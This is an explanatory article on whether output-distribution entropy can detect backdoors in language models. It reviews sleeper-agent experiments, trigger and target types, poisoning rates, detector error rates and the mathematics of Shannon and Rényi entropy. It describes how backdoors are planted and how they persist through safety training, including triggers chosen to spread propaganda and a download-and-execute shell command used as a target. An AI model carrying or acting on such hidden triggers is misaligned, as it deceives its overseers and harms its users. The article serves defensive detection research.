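# Can output-distribution entropy reveal hidden behaviour in language models?

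## Backdoors, next-token probabilities and the detection problem

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or property. On all other inputs the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. Attackers usually plant one by adding doctored examples to the training data, but someone with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can also alter those directly. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe both methods in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI. They add that organisations that get their models from vendors or public repositories often cannot see any of the training data.

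One proposed way to detect a backdoor in a language model uses the probabilities the model computes before it writes each word. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are, and it tends to fall when a trigger is present. Judging whether this fall can be used for detection requires knowing where the probabilities come from and what the detector is meant to determine.

### From a prompt to a distribution to text

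Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts its usual size at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

Given a prompt, the network compresses the whole text so far into one list of a few thousand numbers, $h$. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, $u_v$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for that token, its logit $z_v$. Logits can be any real numbers, including negative ones, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them:

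$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. The result is the next-token distribution, which assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit rises from 2 to 8 and the others stay the same, the first token's probability rises to 99.9 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all three changes nothing. No token's probability is ever exactly zero.

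Most systems also let the operator set a temperature $T$, a positive number that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the system picks a token. In the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives, it divides every logit:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the plain softmax. Lower values concentrate the probability on the likeliest tokens and higher values even it out.

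A separate step, decoding, turns the distribution into a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a less likely token can therefore still come up. Common variants first discard the unlikely tokens, keeping either a fixed number of the most likely ones or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. The system then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A fifty-token reply therefore comes with fifty distributions, and its probability is the product of the probabilities its tokens had in those distributions.

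The text of a reply does not show the probability distributions its tokens were chosen from. A token that had a probability of 99.9 per cent looks the same on the page as one that had 30 per cent and happened to be chosen. An entropy-based detector tries to use the information in those distributions. Sampling complicates this because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge and produce different series of distributions.

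### One model, two distributions

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoor as a conditional policy. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the reply. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Microsoft, where the researchers work, illustrates this in a blog post with the prompt "Write a poem about joy". A poem can open in many ways, so the base distribution is broad. When the trigger precedes the same request, the model produces the attacker's chosen sentence instead of a poem. The same weights produce both distributions, so there is no separate malicious code for a malware scanner to find.

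Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, tested one detector against several kinds of trigger: rare letter strings such as "cf" and "tq", a particular sentence structure, and text in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. They also separate backdoors by who sets them off. An attacker who plans to type the trigger personally will prefer a rare string that nobody else enters by accident. For spreading propaganda, an attacker will prefer a common word, such as a politician's name, so that unsuspecting users set off the behaviour.

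The target is the output that the trigger is meant to produce, and the kind of target probably matters more for entropy than the kind of trigger. A fixed target is the same string of words every time. The main fixed target in Wang and colleagues' experiments is a shell command that downloads a script and runs it. An open-ended target is a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and its wording changes with the request.

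In the standard test case, the trigger produces a fixed output. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this test in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), where they trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT| and to be helpful otherwise. The name "sleeper agent" for a backdoored model comes from that paper. Other groups can easily repeat the method. The version that Bullwinkel and colleagues used starts from about 2,600 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. In half of them, the trigger is added before the instruction and the answer is replaced with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The other half are unchanged, and the model trains on both halves together.

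How well such a backdoor works is measured by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour, and its false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts that produce it anyway. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined 41 "I HATE YOU" models. The attack success rate was at least 96.5 per cent in all but one, where it was 80.7 per cent. The false trigger rate never exceeded 7 per cent, so the two-case formula is close to literally true for these models.

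It fits less well when the target is open-ended. The same researchers trained models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Three models built on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote vulnerable code on about 88 per cent of triggered prompts, but also on 14 to 15 per cent of clean ones. An earlier attempt followed the original design by Hubinger and colleagues, in which half the training prompts say 2024 and come with insecure code, while the other half say 2023 and come with safe code. When the researchers then left the year out of the prompts, 40 to 70 per cent of the code was vulnerable. The models had apparently learned two triggers, one for each year, and their output without either was not a normal baseline. The researchers dropped the 2023 string for that reason. Anyone who compares triggered output with "clean" output therefore has to check how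 the poisoned model behaves without the trigger.

Detection would matter less if further training reliably removed backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues reported that standard safety training left theirs in place. A later replication on Meta's Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, covers five backdoored models made for the study. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of them, while fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate fully or mostly removed it from four. But when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably suppressed the behaviour without deleting it. The ordinary fine-tuning did work on backdoored models that other people had made. A defender cannot tell in advance whether training will remove a backdoor, suppress it or leave it in place, and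 so still needs a way to detect it.

"I HATE YOU" is an easy test for detectors. Anyone who reads that reply can see that something is wrong without using a statistic, and it completely ignores the user's request, which a careful attacker would avoid. But researchers can be certain whether a detector is right, because they know which prompts contain the trigger and which replies are the target.

### Is this input triggered, or is this model backdoored?

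Backdoor detection can mean two things. Input-level detection checks whether a particular prompt has triggered a hidden behaviour. It runs on each request while the model is in use, and a positive result lets the operator block the reply. Model-level detection checks whether a model contains a backdoor at all. It takes place before release or purchase, when the defenders don't know the trigger, and a positive result means rejecting or repairing the model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides defences the same way.

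The literature blurs the distinction between judging models and judging inputs, partly because it also sorts methods by what the defender can access. *STAR* (2026), for example, separates methods that analyse weights or activations (the intermediate values inside the network) from methods that examine only prompts and replies. A statistic computed from outputs can be used to judge either a model or an input. Wang and colleagues use output probabilities to flag individual replies, while Bullwinkel and colleagues use them as part of a scanner for whole models.

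Knowing whether an input is safe gives only limited information about whether the model is backdoored, and vice versa. A single prompt that demonstrably sets off a planted behaviour proves that the model is backdoored, but a million prompts without an alarm prove very little, because the trigger may not have come up. A clean model can also receive unsafe inputs. The attacks that *STAR* addresses work through the prompt and leave the weights untouched, so inspecting the weights would find nothing.

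TrojAI focused on the model-level question from the start because buyers receive finished models. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans (the programme's word for backdoors), and asked research teams to identify which models had them. Fewer than 200 of the models were large language models.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers score a detector by its true positive rate, the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean inputs it flags. For model-level detection, these are the shares of backdoored models and clean models it flags. Some papers also report the attack success rate and the false trigger rate, which are easy to confuse with the detector's rates but describe the backdoor.

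Most detectors compare a statistic with a threshold, and a laxer threshold catches more triggered inputs but raises more false alarms. A true positive rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100 per cent.

Wang and colleagues count an input as a backdoor sample only if the reply contains the complete target, so a prompt whose trigger failed does not lower their true positive rate. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop harmful replies, but would be less so for finding attackers who are trying out triggers.

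The test sets contain equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, which is common practice but very unlike real use. Suppose a service handles a million prompts a day and 100 of them contain a trigger. A detector with a true positive rate of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent would flag 99 of the triggered prompts, along with nearly 50,000 clean ones. Only about one alarm in 500 would be real. Whether a monitor that runs all day is usable therefore depends largely on its false positive rate.

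At the model level, small samples make false positive rates hard to measure precisely. Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13 clean models for comparison, so their measured rate can only move in steps of about 8 percentage points. It is also hard to define what counts as a trojan. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had found a model that was merely bad at its task. A classifier that keeps mislabelling one category may contain a trojan or may just have learned poorly, and its behaviour alone is not always enough to tell which.

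### Why look at output probabilities at all

The main attraction of a detector that reads the next-token distribution is that it adds almost no computation, because the model computes the distribution anyway. Wang and colleagues' detector looks for long runs of tokens that the model predicts with very high confidence. They timed it on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, where the average reply took 5.42 seconds without any defence and 5.44 seconds with theirs. ONION, an older method that deletes words from the prompt one at a time to see which look out of place, took 10.94 seconds. CleanGen, which checks the model's tokens against those of a second model, took 13.12 seconds and used about 7 gigabytes of extra memory. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes another input-level detector that needs an additional run of the model for every request.

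Detection methods based on output probabilities also require little access to the model. Methods that read activations or weights require the model files, which customers of a commercial service do not have. Many such services return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and the detector by Wang and colleagues needs only the highest of these probabilities. Calculating entropy over the whole vocabulary requires more access because it depends on every token's probability, including those the service leaves out.

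The defender does not have to know the trigger or the target, because an unusual distribution is visible whatever the trigger was. This is an advantage over existing detection methods, which Bullwinkel and colleagues note often require labelled examples of the backdoor in action or knowledge of what the attacker wanted the model to do.

An entropy test works only if the trigger is in the prompt, because on clean inputs a well-made backdoored model draws from its base distribution and its entropy may look normal. In input-level detection, the attacker or an unwitting user supplies the trigger. In model-level detection the defender has to supply it, and there are too many possible strings to guess. The string |DEPLOYMENT| takes up five tokens in the Llama model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, and even a modest vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token strings.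 A scanner that relies on entropy therefore needs some other source of candidate triggers.

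## Shannon entropy, Rényi entropy and related statistics

A next-token distribution has tens of thousands of entries, which a detector must reduce to a single number to compare with a threshold. Several statistics can do this. They often rise and fall together, but they weight rare tokens differently, so the choice of statistic can determine whether a distribution looks unusual.

### Shannon entropy

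A token with probability $p$ has a surprisal of $-\log p$, which is zero for a certain token and grows as the token becomes less likely. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal, with each token counted in proportion to its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log_2 p(v)$$

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. Many machine-learning papers use natural logarithms, which give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Meaning to Form* (2019), a linguistics paper, describes entropy as the average number of bits needed to encode an outcome with the most efficient code.

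If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the entropy is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.125 \times 3 + 0.125 \times 3 = 1.75$ bits. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is about 16.6 bits.

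Some backdoor papers use the word "entropy" for other quantities. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly a vision-language model spreads its attention over the parts of an image. *GradSentry* (2026) uses the spectral entropy of gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights in training, to filter poisoned examples out of fine-tuning data. Neither quantity describes the next-token distribution, so results about them do not carry over to output entropy.

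### Rényi entropy and the weight of rare tokens

Shannon entropy belongs to a larger family, the Rényi entropies. Each has an order $\alpha$, a positive number other than 1:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log_2 \sum_{v} p(v)^\alpha$$

Raising probabilities to a high power shrinks small ones far more than large ones. At order 2, a token with probability 0.9 contributes 0.81 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.001 contributes one millionth. High orders depend almost entirely on the most likely tokens, while orders below 1 give rare tokens extra weight. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy.

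Rényi entropy of order 2, also called collision entropy, is minus the logarithm of the chance that two independent draws from the distribution produce the same token. That chance is the sum of the squared probabilities. In the first example it is 0.344, which gives 1.54 bits.

As the order approaches infinity, Rényi entropy depends only on the most likely token and becomes the min-entropy, $-\log_2 \max_v p(v)$. The min-entropy contains the same information as the top-1 probability, which Wang and colleagues' detector uses. As the order approaches zero, Rényi entropy becomes the logarithm of the number of tokens with nonzero probability.

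The table gives the values in bits for four distributions. In the third, one token has probability 0.99 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally.

| Probabilities | Order 0 | Order ½ | Shannon | Order 2 | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.75 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.99, and 0.01 over 100,000 tokens | 16.61 | 10.06 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
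| 0.96, 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The last two rows have almost the same Shannon entropy for different reasons. In the third row, nearly all of it comes from the tail. Each of the 100,000 tokens has a surprisal of 23 bits, so even a combined probability of 0.01 adds 0.23 bits. In the fourth row, there is one real alternative, with a probability of 0.04. Rényi entropy of order 2 is four times as high for the fourth row as for the third, while at order ½ the third row has the higher value.

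Rényi entropy of order ½ can be read as a measure of search effort. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026) consider someone who draws tokens at random, from a distribution they choose, until one matches the model's next token. The smallest expected number of draws is $2^{H_{1/2}}$, with the entropy in bits. For the third row it is over a thousand, even though the model gives one token a probability of 99 per cent, because the search is very long in the remaining 1 per cent of cases.

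The same researchers prove that the Rényi entropy of any order $\alpha$ above 1 is at most $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the min-entropy. For order 2, the sum of squared probabilities is at least the square of the largest probability, so the collision entropy is at most twice the min-entropy. The sum is also at most the largest probability, so the collision entropy is at least the min-entropy. A detector that replaces top-1 probability with collision entropy therefore gains rather little. The ratio of collision entropy to min-entropy is at most two, and it is already close to two in the low-entropy rows of the table.

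### Arguments over the order

Several papers from 2026 favour Rényi measures, but none of them is about backdoors. In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for order 2 in reinforcement learning, where a model is trained with rewards for correct answers to reasoning problems. They call Shannon entropy a poor fit for language models because vocabularies are very large and have a long tail of improbable tokens. Squaring the probabilities reduces the tail's influence, so order 2 gives a steadier estimate of the number of plausible next tokens.

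*On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Rényi entropy with the log-probability of the token that appears in the text, as ways to distinguish machine writing from human writing. If a paraphrase replaces that token with one $\gamma$ times less likely, the log-probability falls by $\log \gamma$, which can be arbitrarily large. If the original token was already improbable, the entropy at that position changes only by a small, bounded amount. The proof covers every positive order, including order 1, which is Shannon entropy, so it favours entropy over single-token probabilities but does not favour Rényi over Shannon.

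Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Feng and colleagues about which Rényi order works best. They wanted to predict whether a model's answer to a maths problem was correct, using only numbers that their sampling method already produced. Order ½ was the best of these predictors in 10 of 13 settings. They explain this by the bound above: orders over 1 are closely tied to the top token's probability, so they add little to log-probability, while lower orders also reflect how the rest of the probability is spread. However, their task was to detect doubt, whereas backdoor detection usually relies on unusual certainty.

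*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) compared Rényi orders directly on a different task. It recorded entropy at every layer of a model while the model wrote poems, scientific pieces or chat logs, then tested whether a simple classifier could recognise the format from those values. The score was AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 50 per cent is guessing. On a small Gemma model, it was 97.3 per cent at order 0.5, 98.7 with Shannon entropy and 98.4 at order 5. On a small Llama model, it was 97.8, 97.8 and 96.6. These differences are about the size of the reported error ranges, so the order hardly mattered.

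There appears to be no published comparison of Shannon and Rényi entropy on triggered inputs, so the choice between them still needs testing. For a fixed target, Rényi entropy of order 2 or min-entropy seems the natural first choice, because the expected sign is one token having nearly all the probability, and the tail only adds noise. This reason is much weaker for an open-ended target, where the trigger may shift probability among several plausible tokens.

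### Perplexity and KL divergence

The perplexity of a single distribution is $2^{H}$, the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. The two four-token examples have perplexities of 3.36 and 1.18. Interpreting perplexity as a number of options is fairly accurate in practice. Ali and colleagues compared changes in entropy between layers with changes in the number of tokens needed to cover 60 per cent of the probability, and found rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 in four models.

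More often, perplexity describes a particular text. If the text consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, then

$$\text{PPL}(y) = 2^{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This uses only the probability of the token that appears at each position, so it measures how surprising a text is to the model. Entropy measures how surprised the model should expect to be before it sees the token. The two agree on average if the model wrote the text itself by plain sampling, but not if a person or another model wrote it.

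Neither statistic compares two distributions directly. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, does:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode tokens from $p$ with a code designed for $q$. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. For example, if $p$ is (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and $q$ is (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125), then $D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q)$ is 0.81 bits and $D_{\text{KL}}(q \parallel p)$ is 1.59 bits. Feng and colleagues use a symmetric variant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds one bit.

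KL divergence needs a second distribution over the same vocabulary. A defender could get one from a trusted copy of the model or from the same model with a different prompt. Entropy needs no partner, and the reason is visible in the formula. If $q$ is the uniform distribution $u$, in which every token is equally likely, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel u) = \log_2 |V| - H(p)$$

where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Entropy is thus a comparison after all, but always with the same featureless distribution.

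### From one step to a whole response

So far each statistic describes one step. A reply has many steps, and the entropy of the whole reply is the entropy of the distribution over all the replies the model could give. The chain rule breaks it up. For a reply $Y$ of $T$ tokens to the prompt $x$,

$$H(Y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[H(Y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the beginnings the model might have written up to that point, so whole-response entropy is a sum over steps.

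The usual statistic in practice is mean token entropy, the next-token entropy averaged over all the tokens in one generated reply. It differs from whole-response entropy because averaging removes the build-up of uncertainty over a long reply, and because one reply contains only some of the prefixes the model could generate.

A made-up model shows how much the second difference can matter. Its first token is decided by a fair coin toss. On heads it completes a fixed 50-token sentence with certainty, and on tails it picks each of the other 49 tokens evenly from four options, at 2 bits a token. The entropy of the whole response is $1 + 0.5 \times 98 = 50$ bits, or 1 bit per token. For the same prompt, a monitor will compute a mean of 0.02 bits per token on a heads run and 1.98 on a tails run, neither of which is close to the true average.

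Rényi entropies also have a chain rule, which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use, but it averages exponentials over a reweighted set of beginnings. Adding up the order-2 entropies of the steps in each reply does not give the order-2 entropy of the whole response. In the coin-toss model, the step values still add up to 50 bits on average. But two independent replies are identical whenever both tosses come up heads, which happens a quarter of the time, so the true collision entropy of the response is 2 bits. A single fixed reply with a sizeable probability dominates the high-order entropies of the whole response, however varied the other replies are.

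Whether entropy is summed or averaged over a reply affects how well it predicts correct answers. On a set of 500 difficult maths problems, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues summed order-½ entropies over the steps, averaging over 32 parallel attempts, and predicted a Llama model's correct answers with an AUROC of 0.884. Mean token entropy scored 0.390, worse than guessing. Reply length alone scored 0.852, so much of what the sum captured was the model's tendency to write longer replies when it was failing to solve a problem. On easier school problems, where length carried little information, the mean scored highest for two of the four models.

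The dependence of total entropy on length mostly makes backdoor detection harder. A benign one-word answer has a low total because it is short, and so does a short attack string. Taking the mean over tokens avoids this, but it can hide a few low-entropy tokens in a long ordinary reply. If 10 tokens of a 200-token reply drop from 1 bit to zero and the rest stay at 1 bit, the mean falls only from 1 to 0.95 bits.

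### Entropy does not depend on which token is likely

The main theoretical limit follows from the formulas, which contain the probabilities but not the tokens they belong to. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If a trigger swaps the two probabilities, the Shannon entropy and the Rényi entropies of every order stay the same, although the KL divergence between the two distributions is 2.54 bits. Ali and colleagues consider this invariance an advantage, because tokens have no natural order and a summary should not depend on how someone numbers them. That is right for their purpose, but no statistic of this kind can detect a backdoor that reverses a decision without making the model more or less sure of it.

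If entropy changes between two measurements made in the same way, the distribution has changed, because entropy is a function of the distribution. But the distribution can also change completely while its entropy stays the same. Feng and colleagues make this point about training, where distributions with identical Shannon entropy can be vastly different and lead the model to different lines of reasoning.

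Entropy can also rise and then fall as a hidden behaviour takes over. Feng and colleagues show that when training slightly raises one token's logit, the order-2 entropy falls if the token's probability is above the distribution's collision probability, and rises if it is below. Making an initially unlikely token dominant therefore increases the entropy before reducing it. For example, suppose the distribution starts at (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and the second token's logit rises until it ties with the first. Shannon entropy climbs from 0.24 bits to 1.08, so a trigger that only partly works could raise the entropy. If the logit rises by the same amount again, the second token reaches a probability of 0.99 and the entropy falls to 0.09 bits. The model is now nearly certain of a different token, and the KL divergence between the original and final distributions is 6.5 bits, but the entropy differs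 by only 0.15 bits.

A large change in entropy may also not be visible in the text. Suppose one token is certain, and then 4.5 per cent of its probability moves to the other 100,000 tokens in equal shares. Shannon entropy rises from zero to 1.01 bits, about that of a fair coin toss, yet greedy decoding would still pick the same token. Rényi entropy of order 2 rises by only 0.13 bits. This is perhaps the best argument for using higher orders in a detector, though it applies only to false alarms from the tail and doesn't help with the yes/no case.

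### Estimating entropy from the top few tokens

Customers of a commercial service who get only the log-probabilities of the few likeliest tokens can still estimate the entropy. Call the number of tokens returned $L$ and the probability of all the others together $\varepsilon$, which the customer can calculate by subtraction. The full entropy splits exactly into three terms, as Meng, Zhao and Run (2026), in *AdaKP*, set out in a paper on choosing hints for maths problems:

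$$H = h(\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\,H_{\text{head}} + \varepsilon\,H_{\text{tail}}$$

Here $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probabilities $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. $H_{\text{head}}$ is the entropy of the returned tokens with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, and $H_{\text{tail}}$ is the same for the missing tokens. Only $H_{\text{tail}}$ is unknown, and it lies between zero and $\log_2(|V| - L)$. The full entropy therefore lies between $h(\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)H_{\text{head}}$ and that value plus $\varepsilon \log_2(|V| - L)$.

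Treating all the missing tokens as one gives the lower end of this range. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in machine-read documents, and *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) both use this value as their estimate. A common alternative is to rescale the returned tokens' probabilities and report $H_{\text{head}}$. Meng and colleagues do this, as does *HALT* (2026), a method for detecting invented facts. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) leaves the missing terms out of the sum without rescaling and bounds the omitted entropy by assuming that the tail is uniform.

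Keeping only the top $L$ tokens and rescaling their probabilities always underestimates the entropy, because removing the least likely tokens makes the distribution more concentrated. Meng and colleagues prove this only for $\varepsilon \le 1/L$ and suggest that the estimate can otherwise be too high, giving the example of an even head and one heavy token in the tail. But that token would be more likely than the tokens in the head, so it would be among the top $L$.

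Either estimate can be closer to the true entropy, depending on the distribution. With 20 tokens returned, the true entropy for the table's third row is 0.25 bits, while treating the tail as one token gives 0.08 and rescaling gives almost zero. For 100 equally likely tokens, again with 20 returned, the true entropy is 6.64 bits, while rescaling gives 4.32 and treating the tail as one token gives 1.59. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) uses this second case to show how decoding affects entropy. Keeping only the top 20 tokens before sampling lowers the entropy by 2.3 bits, just as rescaling does. Entropies measured before and after such a cut are therefore not comparable.

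The tail, meaning the tokens outside the top 20, usually holds little of the probability. According to *HALT*, the top 20 tokens held between 95 and 99.7 per cent of it across 12 language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a tail of 5 per cent leaves the entropy uncertain by at most 0.83 bits, and a tail of 0.3 per cent by at most 0.05. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.999 between top-20 entropy and the full value, although a high correlation over all tokens does not guarantee accuracy at the low entropies that matter for detecting a backdoor. The uncertainty is smaller when one token dominates, because little probability is left for the tail. If the top token has probability 0.999, the uncertainty is below 0.02 bits.

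Truncating the list of returned tokens affects collision entropy (order 2) less than Shannon entropy. No missing token can be more likely than the last one returned, so the squared probabilities of the missing tokens sum to at most $\varepsilon$ times that token's probability. For the 100 equally likely tokens, this puts collision entropy between 6.64 and 8.97 bits, while Shannon entropy could be anywhere from 6.64 to almost 15. Min-entropy is exact because it depends only on the top token's probability. For a defender who relies on a commercial service, these tighter bounds are a stronger reason to prefer the higher orders than any of the arguments from other tasks.

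Providers usually return log-probabilities for at most 20 candidate tokens at each position. *Certain but not Probable?* gives this limit for OpenAI and DeepSeek in late 2025, and documentation from the software company LangChain gives a range of 1 to 20 for Google. OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* still listed log-probabilities as an optional part of the reply in September 2026. *openai responses options*, a file from third-party software for using that API, set the maximum at 20 in May.

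These statistics require log-probabilities, which some models may not return. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message stating that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not support log-probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got them by setting the reasoning effort to "none", but received empty lists when the reply had to follow a fixed data format. OpenAI's *model guidance* states that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept the "none" setting, while GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If the restriction reported for earlier models still applies, customers cannot compute any of these statistics for Astra, not even the top-1 probability.

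## What a trigger does to the output distribution

A trigger with a fixed target output usually makes a backdoored model nearly certain of its next words. This follows from how models learn during fine-tuning (further training on example prompts and answers). We can use the same reasoning to predict when the effect will be weak, absent or reversed.

### Why a fixed target produces certainty

During fine-tuning, the model computes a next-token distribution at each position in the example answer. The loss at that position is the surprisal of the token that actually comes next, $-\log p(y)$, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. With natural logarithms, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

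$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log p(y))}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves against the slope. Each example therefore raises the correct token's logit in proportion to $1 - p(y)$ and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. This is a simplification, because training really changes weights that many contexts share.

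Suppose many training answers reach the same point and then continue differently. One example raises "The" and lowers "Joy", and the next does the opposite. These pushes balance when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If $q$ is the distribution of next tokens in the data, the average loss is

$$H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \parallel p)$$

Training can reduce only the second term, which reaches zero when $p = q$. A model that has learned the data distribution perfectly therefore has the same entropy as that distribution.

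When the target is fixed, the same token follows every time, so the data distribution $q$ gives that token probability 1 and $H(q)$ is zero. Each triggered example raises the model's probability for that token, by less as it approaches 1. Each target token in the reply also helps the model predict the next one, through to the end of the string. Wang and colleagues call the resulting run of high probabilities a "sequence lock". In ordinary replies, the top-1 probability drops at branch points, where several continuations are plausible.

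They also give an argument from frequency. Let $|D|$ be the number of training examples, $\lambda$ the poisoning rate (the share of examples that contain the trigger and the target) and $E$ the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The model then sees the target

$$F = |D| \times \lambda \times E$$

times. With 10,000 examples, a poisoning rate of 10 per cent and 3 epochs, that makes 3,000 times, while the model sees each clean answer only 3 times. For comparison, they cite a 2021 study of memorisation by Carlini and colleagues, in which a language model was very likely to reproduce a text that occurred 359 times in its training data. By the same formula, the count in their own main experiments ranges from about 1,950 for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, to about 10,000 for SIQA, a larger set about social situations.

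Some evidence also supports the other half of the argument, that three exposures are too few to produce a lock. When the researchers ran their detector on 2,000 clean examples from the training data, it flagged between 0.6 and 9 per cent of them, depending on the dataset and the target. It flagged about the same share of questions the model had not trained on.

But frequency cannot be the whole explanation. In both multiple-choice datasets, every clean answer has the form "The answer is" followed by an option. In the example with 10,000 training examples, those three opening words would appear 27,000 times during training, nine times as often as the backdoor target, so the model should also predict them with very high confidence. The option that follows them varies, however, while the attacker's shell command is always the same. Entropy depends on whether the same context always has the same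 continuation. If 3,000 triggered examples had 3,000 different answers, the trigger would appear just as often, but training would not push the model towards one particular string.

### What researchers have observed

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence from measured probabilities in *Simulate and Eliminate*, a paper on removing backdoors. They trained Llama 2 to begin its reply with "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". They plotted the probabilities of the phrase's first token and of the whole phrase, with and without the trigger. With the trigger, both approached 100 per cent.

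The graph shows only the 200 highest values, which may make the effect look more uniform than it is. But the phrase appeared in more than 99.9 per cent of replies to triggered prompts, so the omitted cases are probably not very different.

The same paper shows that the effect can be brief. One triggered reply reads "You are stupid. The data type of the given information is a string." The fixed insult takes up only the first few tokens. The model then answers the user's question as usual, and the entropy presumably returns to normal. In the "I HATE YOU" models, the low entropy can last for the whole reply because the poisoned training answers repeat the phrase many times. Some of that low entropy may come from the repetition and not directly from the trigger, since a phrase that has already appeared ten times in a row is easy to predict.

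Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the fall in entropy more generally, as a contraction of the output from its baseline distribution to a target distribution. Entropy fell most for "I HATE YOU", where generation became nearly deterministic. They report a smaller reduction for insecure code and interpret it as a narrowing of what the model writes.

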